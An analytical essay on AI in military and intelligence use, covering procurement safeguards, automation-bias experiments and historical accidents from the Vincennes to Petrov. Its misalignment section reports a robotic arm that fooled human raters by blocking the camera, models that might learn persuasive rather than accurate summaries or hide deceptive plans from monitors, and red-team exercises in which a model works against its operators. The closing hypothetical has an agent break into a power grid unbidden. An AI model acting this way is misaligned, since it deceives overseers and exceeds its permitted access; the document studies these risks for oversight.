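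The contract needs separate limits on misses and false alarms, because a model can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on either one. Suppose the supplier advertises 99 percent accuracy, and only four of the day's 4,000 reports matter. A program that ignored every report would be 99.9 percent accurate. A model that is right 99 percent of the time about both kinds of report will usually catch all four important ones, but it will also flag about 40 that don't matter, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. Analysts can work with that rate if they expect it, but analysts who were told "99 percent" may take every alarm seriously or soon stop using the model.

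The size of the test matters too. When a model misses none of the n important reports in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A model with a perfect score on 30 reports could still miss one in ten. The agency would need a perfect score on about 300 to be confident that the model misses no more than one in a hundred. It may not have 300 real reports, because countries rarely prepare to attack each other. The testers would then have to write realistic imitations, and the buyer should trust the result less.

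All this takes money and time. Retesting can leave analysts using an old model with a known security flaw while the agency checks the new one. A sensible compromise would be a short automatic test for small updates and a full test for new models. Demanding all of these terms for low-risk software, such as a tool that formats travel claims, would waste public money.

### When a model learns the wrong goal

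The terms in the table mostly deal with a model that makes mistakes. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper on misaligned models in national security, argues that buyers should treat misalignment as a separate problem. A more capable model will usually make fewer mistakes, but if it has learned the wrong goal, it may also be better at pursuing it. Such a model can pass its tests, because the right and wrong goals may call for the same behaviour until something unusual happens. Its errors may also all push in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

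CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people watch through a camera and rate its attempts. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The model for analysts could have a similar fault if its developer trained it on analysts' ratings. It may have learned to write summaries that analysts find convincing, whether or not they are accurate. If the acceptance test measured how much analysts liked the summaries, this fault would raise the model's score.

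CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers for sensitive work, so that one company's model can check the other's. This helps only if the second model is nearly as capable as the first and doesn't share its faults. CNAS also recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators. The team gets the access the model would have, such as email or a code repository, and looks for ways to do harm without setting off an alarm. The exercise might show that the analysts' model needs permission to read reports but not to delete them.

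A buyer who knows only a little about AI could write a harmful contract clause. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors sometimes catch a model planning to deceive someone. A buyer who has just learned this might want to reject any model whose reasoning contains such plans. CNAS warns that this would encourage developers to train models to hide the plans, which would leave monitors unable to catch them. A better clause would give the agency access to the reasoning and require the developer to investigate what the agency finds.

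Much of CNAS's evidence comes from laboratory experiments, some of them contrived. CNAS acknowledged in March 2026 that models had behaved worse in experiments than in real use, but this is less reassuring now that models have broken into real computer systems, as they did that summer. Some of CNAS's advice is also hard to carry out. For example, it wants developers to prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets, but nobody has fully adapted the existing cryptographic techniques to this purpose. Congress has at least required intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them, including commercial models for classified work.

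### The USS John S. McCain

Armed forces bought software badly long before they bought AI. Ding argues that many military accidents start years before the crew makes a mistake, when officials and contractors design software without listening enough to the people who will use it. American contractors have typically fixed the requirements at the start, then designed, built and tested the system in that order. Users give feedback near the end, when changes are expensive. They may get confusing controls or hazards the designers never thought of, and when they point out a hazard, everyone may agree that it is too expensive to fix. Ding applies this argument to the Patriot and Vincennes accidents, among others.

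On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The crew steered with touch screens. About an hour earlier, the commander had put the navigation system into backup mode, which let sailors at different stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. Crews told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident.

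The Navy had announced the contract for the system in 2008. It employed specialists in how people use machines, but did not consult them when it modernised the system. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It dismissed the ship's top officers, but held nobody responsible for how it had bought the software.

The acquisition officers needed only to know that the Navy had experts on touch screens, and to ask them and a few sailors before choosing the controls. A course could teach that in an afternoon. But the sailors who switched off the screens already understood the problem and had no say in the purchase, so teaching them more would not have changed the decision.

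Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development team. The team had built its tools in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the programmers made several repairs within 12 hours.

Better software might not have prevented the McCain collision, because the crew were exhausted and poorly trained on the system. Kabul was a single mission, as Ding acknowledges, and a software failure there would have been less dangerous. All four of Ding's cases are American, and Ding chose three of them because an accident happened. The cases show how bad buying can contribute to an accident, but not how often it does.

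### Locks on nuclear weapons

The example that most closely fits the whole theory, from learning to lower risk, comes from the early 1960s. The United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, and in late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited some of the units that held them. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also saw how the allies kept the weapons. According to *Harold Agnew* (Bartman, 2026), a lone soldier with a rifle at one air base was responsible for stopping any unauthorised take-off with an American bomb.

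The legislators on the committee came to doubt that the United States still controlled the weapons. They even asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of a National Security Archive briefing. Agnew, the physicist, saw an engineering problem. Anyone who had a weapon could probably use it, but a coded switch inside could stop people who didn't have the code. He took the idea to Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, and showed the committee an early version of the device, which engineers later called a permissive action link.

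The armed services opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier to use, and they cared more about readiness. Feaver (2017) explains that a country wants its nuclear weapons always to work when leaders order it and never to work otherwise, but measures that help with one can hurt the other. The Chiefs knew far more about nuclear weapons than most members of Congress, so a course wouldn't have changed their minds. One of their memoranda alarmed a State Department lawyer because it assumed that units in the field would use the weapons "when and how they see fit".

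President Kennedy learned about the problem from the committee's report, then asked Wiesner, his science adviser, what he could do about it. Wiesner's reply survives with the order that followed, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It is a good example of a useful briefing. Wiesner first asked what the locks were for, and listed four possible aims:

- stopping a single deranged person;
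- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
- preventing American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle;
- making the weapons useless to anyone who seized them.

Wiesner thought the available locks would help a great deal with the deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but couldn't fully protect a stolen weapon. For that, the weapon would need to destroy itself if a thief tampered with the lock. He gave Kennedy five options, each with a cost and a completion date. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for quick take-off. The largest covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those with American forces, and would take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest eight days after the date on Wiesner's memo.

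Almost every premise of the argument holds in this case. The information reached people with power over budgets and weapons, and it changed their views. A workable device already existed, and the president could overrule the generals. The locks very probably lowered the risk, although nobody can count the unauthorised explosions they prevented.

It is less certain what would have happened without the visits and the demonstration. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* says it's unclear who first had the idea or who got it through the government, so Agnew may deserve less credit than the story suggests. There were also strong political reasons to want locks. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that the Soviet Union was extremely worried about German access to nuclear weapons, and that Congress was nervous about unstable allies. The Pentagon also wanted to put small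 nuclear weapons near the West German border, where an invading army might capture them. Someone would probably have proposed locks eventually, but the visits and the demonstration most likely made them arrive sooner, which mattered in a decade with several nuclear crises.

### The code of eight zeros

A lock does little good if the people it should stop know the code. Under Wiesner's memo, commanders at any level could hold the combination, and so could the American officer guarding the weapon if necessary. Wiesner presented this as an advantage because it would make the weapons as ready to use as before, but it would also have left control over them little changed.

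The most famous claim about what happened next comes from Bruce Blair, who in the 1970s was a launch officer for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. He wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missile's launch locks to 00000000 so that nothing would delay a launch. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Blair's account that McNamara, who had ordered the locks as defence secretary, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" to hear this. The military denied the story to Congress in 2014, saying that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable the missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

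Blair (2015) answered by citing a 1973 manual, which told crews that the switches would normally be set to 00000000, and the launch checklist, which had no step for entering anything else. Blair also quoted the Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it to crews with the launch order. In *Almost Everything in “Dr. Strangelove” Was True*, Schlosser reports that more than one source confirmed the zeros. Blair seems to be right on the main point, that until 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, whether or not eight zeros count as a code.

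But the zeros don't show that anyone disobeyed Kennedy's 1962 order. The order covered weapons in NATO commands, and Bellovin explains that the Minuteman system wasn't a permissive action link. A permissive action link is inside the bomb, while the Minuteman controls regulated the missile that carried it. The case is better evidence about a similar safeguard, which was mostly nominal for about 15 years because the organisation running it cared more about launching quickly.

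In Blair's account, the repair came from a plan to save money, not from anyone learning about the danger. The Air Force wanted fewer crews, so it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, and it then needed a real lock to stop the other from launching alone.

An AI contract can fail in the same way. The agency in the example might give its duty officer the right to suspend the model, but make it clear that using that right would damage the officer's career. The retest after each update might become a form that someone signs without running any tests. Officials who get a good clause into a contract therefore need someone outside the office to check a year later whether it is being followed.

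### The 2026 memorandum

The White House directive of June 2026 puts speed first, as Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) emphasises. But an informed buyer could use several of the directive's provisions to make a purchase safer.

The most useful requirement in Trump's directive is that no company be able to materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency whose analysts use a model could require a retest before approving a change. The directive also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A buyer could write that into a contract by specifying who can correct the model and how quickly.

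Under the same provision, no company may have the ability to disable the system or prevent its use. A supplier that switched off a model during a war could get soldiers killed. But a developer may be the first to discover that its model has a dangerous fault, perhaps because another customer reports it. If the developer can't switch the model off, the government needs someone with the authority to act whom the developer can reach at any hour.

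The deadlines make careful buying harder. Trump gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their procurement processes so that they could adopt the most advanced models rapidly. The new AI curriculum and draft methods for testing AI systems were due the same day, and the draft methods then had to go to the White House for review. Even if every office met its deadline, agencies were supposed to be ready to buy faster before most of their buyers could take the course or read the final testing methods.

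### The dispute over terms of use

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over who should set limits on the use of commercial models. Anthropic wanted to keep prohibiting the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Amodei explained Anthropic's position publicly on 26 February, and two days later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

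The two sides disagreed partly about facts. According to CNAS, the dispute stemmed in part from different views about how to deal with unreliable and misaligned models in military use. Testers can investigate whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon, and officials who understood the tests could argue with Anthropic on equal terms. But the two sides also disagreed about who should decide, and even a perfect understanding of AI might not settle that. It was reasonable for the Pentagon to object to a private company having a veto over lawful military operations, and for Anthropic to refuse to sell a product for a use it considered unsafe.

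Breaking Defense reads the June directive as a response to this dispute, because it orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict the government's use of their AI. The directive's wording is narrower. It covers only repeated breaches of the directive's policies, and agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. The NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos at the time, and Breaking Defense notes that the directive allows a waiver for it. The government apparently found the model too useful to give up, even though it wanted to punish the supplier.

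The directive doesn't stop the government from limiting its own use of AI. An official who agreed with Anthropic about autonomous weapons could put the same limit in the agency's approval document without giving any company a veto. This protection would be weaker, though, because the official's superiors could remove it at any time.

### What stops informed buyers

Ignorance causes some bad purchases, and misalignment is new enough that many buyers probably haven't heard of it. Many respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey also worried that the government depends on its suppliers for expertise. Knowledge is particularly useful when a better contract clause costs almost nothing, such as one that requires the supplier to give notice of every update.

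In most of the cases here, however, somebody already knew about the problem. Sailors knew the touch screens were dangerous, and launch crews knew the code was all zeros. The Pentagon's last two directors of operational testing warned in War on the Rocks (2025) about fielding software without rigorous tests, after they had left the job. The problem seems to have been a lack of authority more than a lack of knowledge. Permissive action links succeeded largely because it was the president who finally understood the problem.

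Staff shortages can also prevent an informed buyer from acting. A buyer can ask for a retest after every update and not get one because nobody is free to do it. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reported in June 2026 that the federal cybersecurity agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's main civilian testers of AI models, doesn't appear in the directive. Horizon runs fellowships that place experts in government, so it has an interest in pointing out shortages, but these facts are easy to check.

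A supplier's bargaining power depends on how many good alternatives the buyer has. If three models are comparable, the buyer can insist on access for outside testers and drop any company that refuses. If one model is far ahead, its developer can refuse most of the terms in the table, and the buyer's superiors will probably tell them to sign anyway. A buyer who understands AI is in a slightly better position, because they may realise that the second-best model is good enough for a task like sorting reports.

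Courses for acquisition officers would probably achieve more if their superiors attended too. Even when an officer has written a contract that requires retesting, a superior decides whether the analysts can wait three weeks for the results.

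## Trusting AI advice in military operations

Even a carefully tested system will sometimes be wrong, so somebody has to decide on the spot whether to believe it. More soldiers now face that decision. In its 2026 war against Iran, the US military used Maven, a system that finds possible targets in images and other data, to give commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war, an Army corps with Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Each person's judgement matters a lot more in a team that small.

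### Two ways to misjudge a system

Automation bias, or trusting a system too much, has an opposite called algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that deserves to be followed. Experiments usually sort the outcomes like this:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is incorrect | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

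The table leaves out errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. An analyst who never reads the reports a model marked as unimportant may make this error for months without finding out.

One wrong decision doesn't prove that an analyst is biased toward an AI system's advice. Suppose a system interprets images correctly 95 percent of the time and an analyst working alone does so 70 percent of the time. The analyst should usually follow the system, and will occasionally be wrong as a result. Such a mistake is bad luck unless the analyst could have caught it by looking at the image.

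Training officers to be wary of AI can also make them too wary. After a whole day of seeing how AI fails, they may be so suspicious that they ignore a correct warning. Better technology doesn't solve the problem either, because people who hardly ever see a system fail tend to stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

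### A little knowledge

Horowitz and Kahn, who argued in 2020 for teaching officials about AI, later tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

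After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant played ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions said it had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them.

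Horowitz and Kahn also scored everyone's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little think they understand it, and those who know a lot are aware of its limits.

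Short courses on AI could backfire. An official who knows very little about AI and spends two days learning about it might come away with a moderate understanding and rely on it more than before.

But the curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It counts every changed answer, so following correct advice raised it as much as following wrong advice. A separate result is more relevant to judgement. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes made after an algorithm's advice were improvements for those who scored low on AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. This fits the idea that a lot of knowledge helps, but it is little evidence of whether a small amount does harm.

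The falling part of the curve also depends on very few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. In the fitted equation, a person's background score B changes the log-odds of switching (a rescaled probability) by 1.289B − 1.547B², which peaks at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The average participant scored 0.23, and about three quarters scored below 0.31, so most of the sample was on the rising side. The 16 percent figure appears to be the equation's value for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score anyone got was 0.86. At that score the equation gives about 19 percent, close to the 20 percent at the bottom of the scale.

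Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, rather than teaching anyone about it. Those people probably differed in other ways too.

Skill at the task also seems to have mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got every round wrong. A radar operator who excels at reading radar tracks may therefore be harder to mislead than one who can explain how a neural network learns. But confidence can also make people reject good advice, which is a concern because security officials tend to be overconfident.

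### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where everyone is taught something about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
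| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, less than half the public's rate of 143 in 1,592. The analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The second row is the better measure of how often people followed wrong advice, because the first includes trials in which the advice was right.

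Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that training works. It may well work, but this experiment can't establish that because it didn't assign people to West Point at random. The academy selects its cadets from many applicants, then teaches them about weapons, decisions under pressure and AI. The selection or any part of the teaching could explain why the cadets did better.

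Another problem is that the public took the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't require any knowledge of technology. That's true, but people's reactions to an AI that disagrees with them could easily have changed in that time.

The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The public got 52 percent right in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of it.

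The AI background score didn't predict who followed wrong advice, which is awkward for advocates of AI courses. In a regression that also adjusted for age, sex and attitudes to AI, the score's coefficient was 0.069 with a standard error of 0.116, so the true effect could easily be zero. The coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937, with a standard error of 0.371. Something about the cadets made a difference, but it doesn't seem to have been anything the score measured.

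Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets had moved further along the earlier study's curve, towards well-judged trust. However, the cadets' average score of 0.41 is almost exactly at the curve's peak, where people should be most easily swayed by AI. The two studies calculated the score slightly differently, but the curve still looks like a poor explanation of the cadets' success.

Giving more weight to advice from well-tested systems looks like something a course could teach. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5 percent of recommendations from a teammate described as well tested, and 4.6 percent of those from one described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between them, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The descriptions didn't help anyone judge the advice in the experiment, because both kinds of teammate were wrong equally often. Outside the experiment, asking how thoroughly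 a system has been tested is a good habit, provided the answer doesn't come only from the company selling it.

The figures for algorithm aversion, which apparently show both groups rejecting correct advice in nearly half of all trials, are probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and should have received AI advice in about four ninths of them, or about 524 trials. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the experiment provides very little evidence about how common algorithm aversion is, or whether West Point reduces it.

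Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets in their early twenties may also behave differently from colonels with 20 years of habits. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite attitude surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but held cautious views about its proper use and oversight. Those answers are encouraging, but the surveys measured attitudes rather than how officers would act with only seconds left.

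Advice from a language model may be harder to judge than the advice in these experiments, where the AI only labeled an aircraft friendly or hostile. A language model can also give fluent reasons for its answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. Officers may therefore accept wrong answers from a chatbot more often than the aircraft task suggests.

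### Two similar weapons and opposite mistakes

Accidents with older automated weapons provide evidence from real operations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire defensive missiles without a human command. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic firing the Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and its training material warned them that the equipment could fail.

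On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but their training hadn't focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

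This is the standard example of automation bias, but more sceptical soldiers might also have fired, because the battery's crew had little information beyond the computer's classification. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed without the aircrew knowing. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers couldn't see the wider airspace.

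The second shootdown involved a different kind of mistake. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes it from the perspective of the Army psychologist who afterwards led the effort to improve Patriot crews' vigilance. After the Tornado was lost, units began keeping their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile shot down a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

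The officer either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. This error is closer to the steering confusion on the USS John S. McCain than to accepting bad advice. The standby step was meant as a safeguard but created a new way to fire by accident. Practising that exact sequence of orders might have helped, but general warnings about trusting computers wouldn't have helped much.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system for nuclear war, but conditions in Iraq were very different. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles among 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Hawley counts only 11 engagements in total, so the two mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up nearly one in five. Measured against all coalition flights, the rate is about one in 20,000, which would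 look very good in a test report. But as with the model for intelligence analysts, someone deciding whether to trust an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are real.

People in the Army already knew about the danger. Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Patriot had also positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises. An Army briefing after the shootdowns recommended operating the system manually. Better-informed soldiers at the console could have questioned a particular alarm, but they hadn't chosen the default mode or written the training that taught them to trust it.

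The Army changed its training afterwards to teach crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications. But Hawley reports that the training didn't get much longer, and that soldiers still left these jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests of new software, especially when crews faced something they hadn't practised. Hawley recommends giving them difficult cases instead of rote drills. But a general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a system that almost never needs help.

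The Navy's accident came from trusting the equipment too little. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Aegis recorded the plane climbing throughout, but a sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain's air defence adviser passed this on without checking the screen in front of them, which would have shown the climb.

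Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. But according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, so that decision was left to people. The F-14 label came from a separate device, on which a sailor had briefly seen a military code, probably from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The crew misread accurate data rather than rejecting a recommendation, so the case only loosely fits the definition of algorithm aversion.

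Medical experts who advised the investigators thought "scenario fulfillment" might explain the false reports. Once the sailor was convinced that the plane was a fighter, stress may have led them to perceive it acting like one. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. Sailors on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the plane was an airliner, and their captain decided it wasn't a threat.

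The investigators thought the Vincennes's captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude reports were decisive. The plane was flying towards the ship from an airfield that the military also used, and it hadn't answered any warnings. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the plane and deciding to fire. The ship's large screens couldn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe wanted that changed. This would probably have helped the crew more than teaching them about automation.

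A course that simply made people more sceptical of machines might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made the Vincennes crew even less likely to consult their screens. Patriot crews needed to know what a false track looks like, and the Vincennes crew needed to check the altitude on their screens before repeating it. A general course on AI is unlikely to teach either lesson, because each is specific to the equipment.

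### From an accident to a catastrophe

None of these accidents started a war. A mistake like this could kill millions of people only if it affected a much larger decision before anyone corrected it.

This could happen if the mistake travels up the chain of command. The crew of the Vincennes told their task force commander that an F-14 was approaching, and he agreed to the attack because there was no time to verify the report. Crowe then told the public that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A sailor's misperception had become the official American account. If the other country had been a nuclear power preparing to retaliate, the president might have had to make decisions based on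 that account.

Having more people check a warning provides less protection if they all depend on the same source. Suppose an analyst and a commander each fail to catch one false alarm in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they rely on the same AI-written summary, they may miss the same false alarms, and both could miss close to one in ten. Three other people on the Vincennes supported the report that the plane was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

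AI could also spread a single mistake across many units. Human operators make different mistakes at different times, but 50 units using the same model could all misclassify the same harmless radar signal at once. If several of them fired, the other country would have good reason to think the attack was planned. And if AI allows a targeting cell to have 20 people instead of 2,000, there are fewer chances for someone to notice that something is wrong.

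Misplaced trust or distrust in AI could lead to catastrophe most directly through nuclear warning systems. An officer who trusts such a system too much may pass on a false alarm, as nearly happened more than once during the Cold War. One who trusts it too little may dismiss accurate data showing that no attack is under way, much as the Vincennes crew overlooked the airliner's altitude. Even slightly better judgement in these jobs could matter enormously. Teaching thousands of other soldiers to question AI is also worthwhile, because it would probably prevent some friendly-fire deaths. But it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe than teaching the few hundred people who handle nuclear warnings or choose targets near a nuclear power's forces.

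## Behaviour in crises

A nuclear crisis may leave leaders only minutes to act, so they must learn anything they need to know about AI, or put it in a plan, before the crisis starts. A watch officer who knows how a warning system fails might doubt a false alarm. A government that knows AI systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes might recognise a rival's accident instead of treating it as an attack. Officials might also stop a runaway AI system sooner if they have thought about the possibility beforehand.

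### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch near Moscow, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system.

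Petrov knew the early-warning system well. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Petrov was an engineer who worked on the system and only occasionally served as watch officer. He knew that the military had rushed it into service and that it still had faults.

Suppose an officer thinks the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and knows that the warning system raises a false alarm about one night in 1,000. If the system never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001), or about 1 percent. An officer who believes the system never raises false alarms would be certain that missiles were coming. But if war seems close, and the first officer puts the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 50 percent. Tensions were high in September 1983 because a Soviet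 fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on the 1st, killing 269 people. Petrov later told the BBC that he had thought the odds were about 50-50.

So Petrov needed other evidence too. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Colleagues watching the satellite pictures couldn't see a launch, and ground radar detected no missiles. He told The Washington Post in 1999 that he'd had "a funny feeling" in his gut. He also thought his civilian education had helped, because the other watch officers were career soldiers who had learned to follow orders.

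It's therefore hard to say how much his knowledge of the system contributed, especially as most of the story comes from what he remembered years later. It's also unclear what would have happened if he had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started a war, because a launch decision needed confirmation from several sources.

More generally, it is hard to learn from such cases because every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. An officer who dismissed all of them without thinking would have a perfect record. Petrov seems to have reasoned well, but we can't tell that from the outcome alone.

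### Which countries would trust AI with nuclear warnings

Horowitz worries that AI could leave nobody in Petrov's position. A military that trusted its warning software might employ fewer watch officers, or its officers might stop questioning the software. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones. A watch officer who knew this would have good reason to doubt an alarm raised in conditions the simulations had left out.

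Horowitz expects the danger to depend mainly on how confident a country is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first few minutes has more reason to automate than one that can take time to check a warning because it is sure it could still retaliate. Horowitz thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers is consistent with this. Autocrats may have a further motive, because automation removes the risk that people will refuse an order to launch.

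In Horowitz's account, people trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after some accidents, even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. Trust comes to match reliability only with experience. Too little trust could be harmful in a nuclear crisis, because good software might detect a real launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Even so, Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust may be the safer mistake in missile warning.

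He recommends teaching everyone from warning operators to senior policymakers what algorithms can and can't do. But he acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear systems. He also gives reasons to think the danger is exaggerated, mainly that militaries test their equipment strictly and are very reluctant to give up control of their most destructive weapons.

If Horowitz is right about second strikes, teaching may not help much where the danger is greatest. The officers who most need it work for governments that American courses don't reach. Those governments also wouldn't be automating out of ignorance. A general who fears losing the whole arsenal in ten minutes could understand how a warning system fails and still decide that automation is the smaller risk.

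### Accident or attack

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid while American and Chinese warships are following each other near Taiwan. Nobody told the agent to break in, and the company hasn't noticed yet. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the United States is preparing for war.

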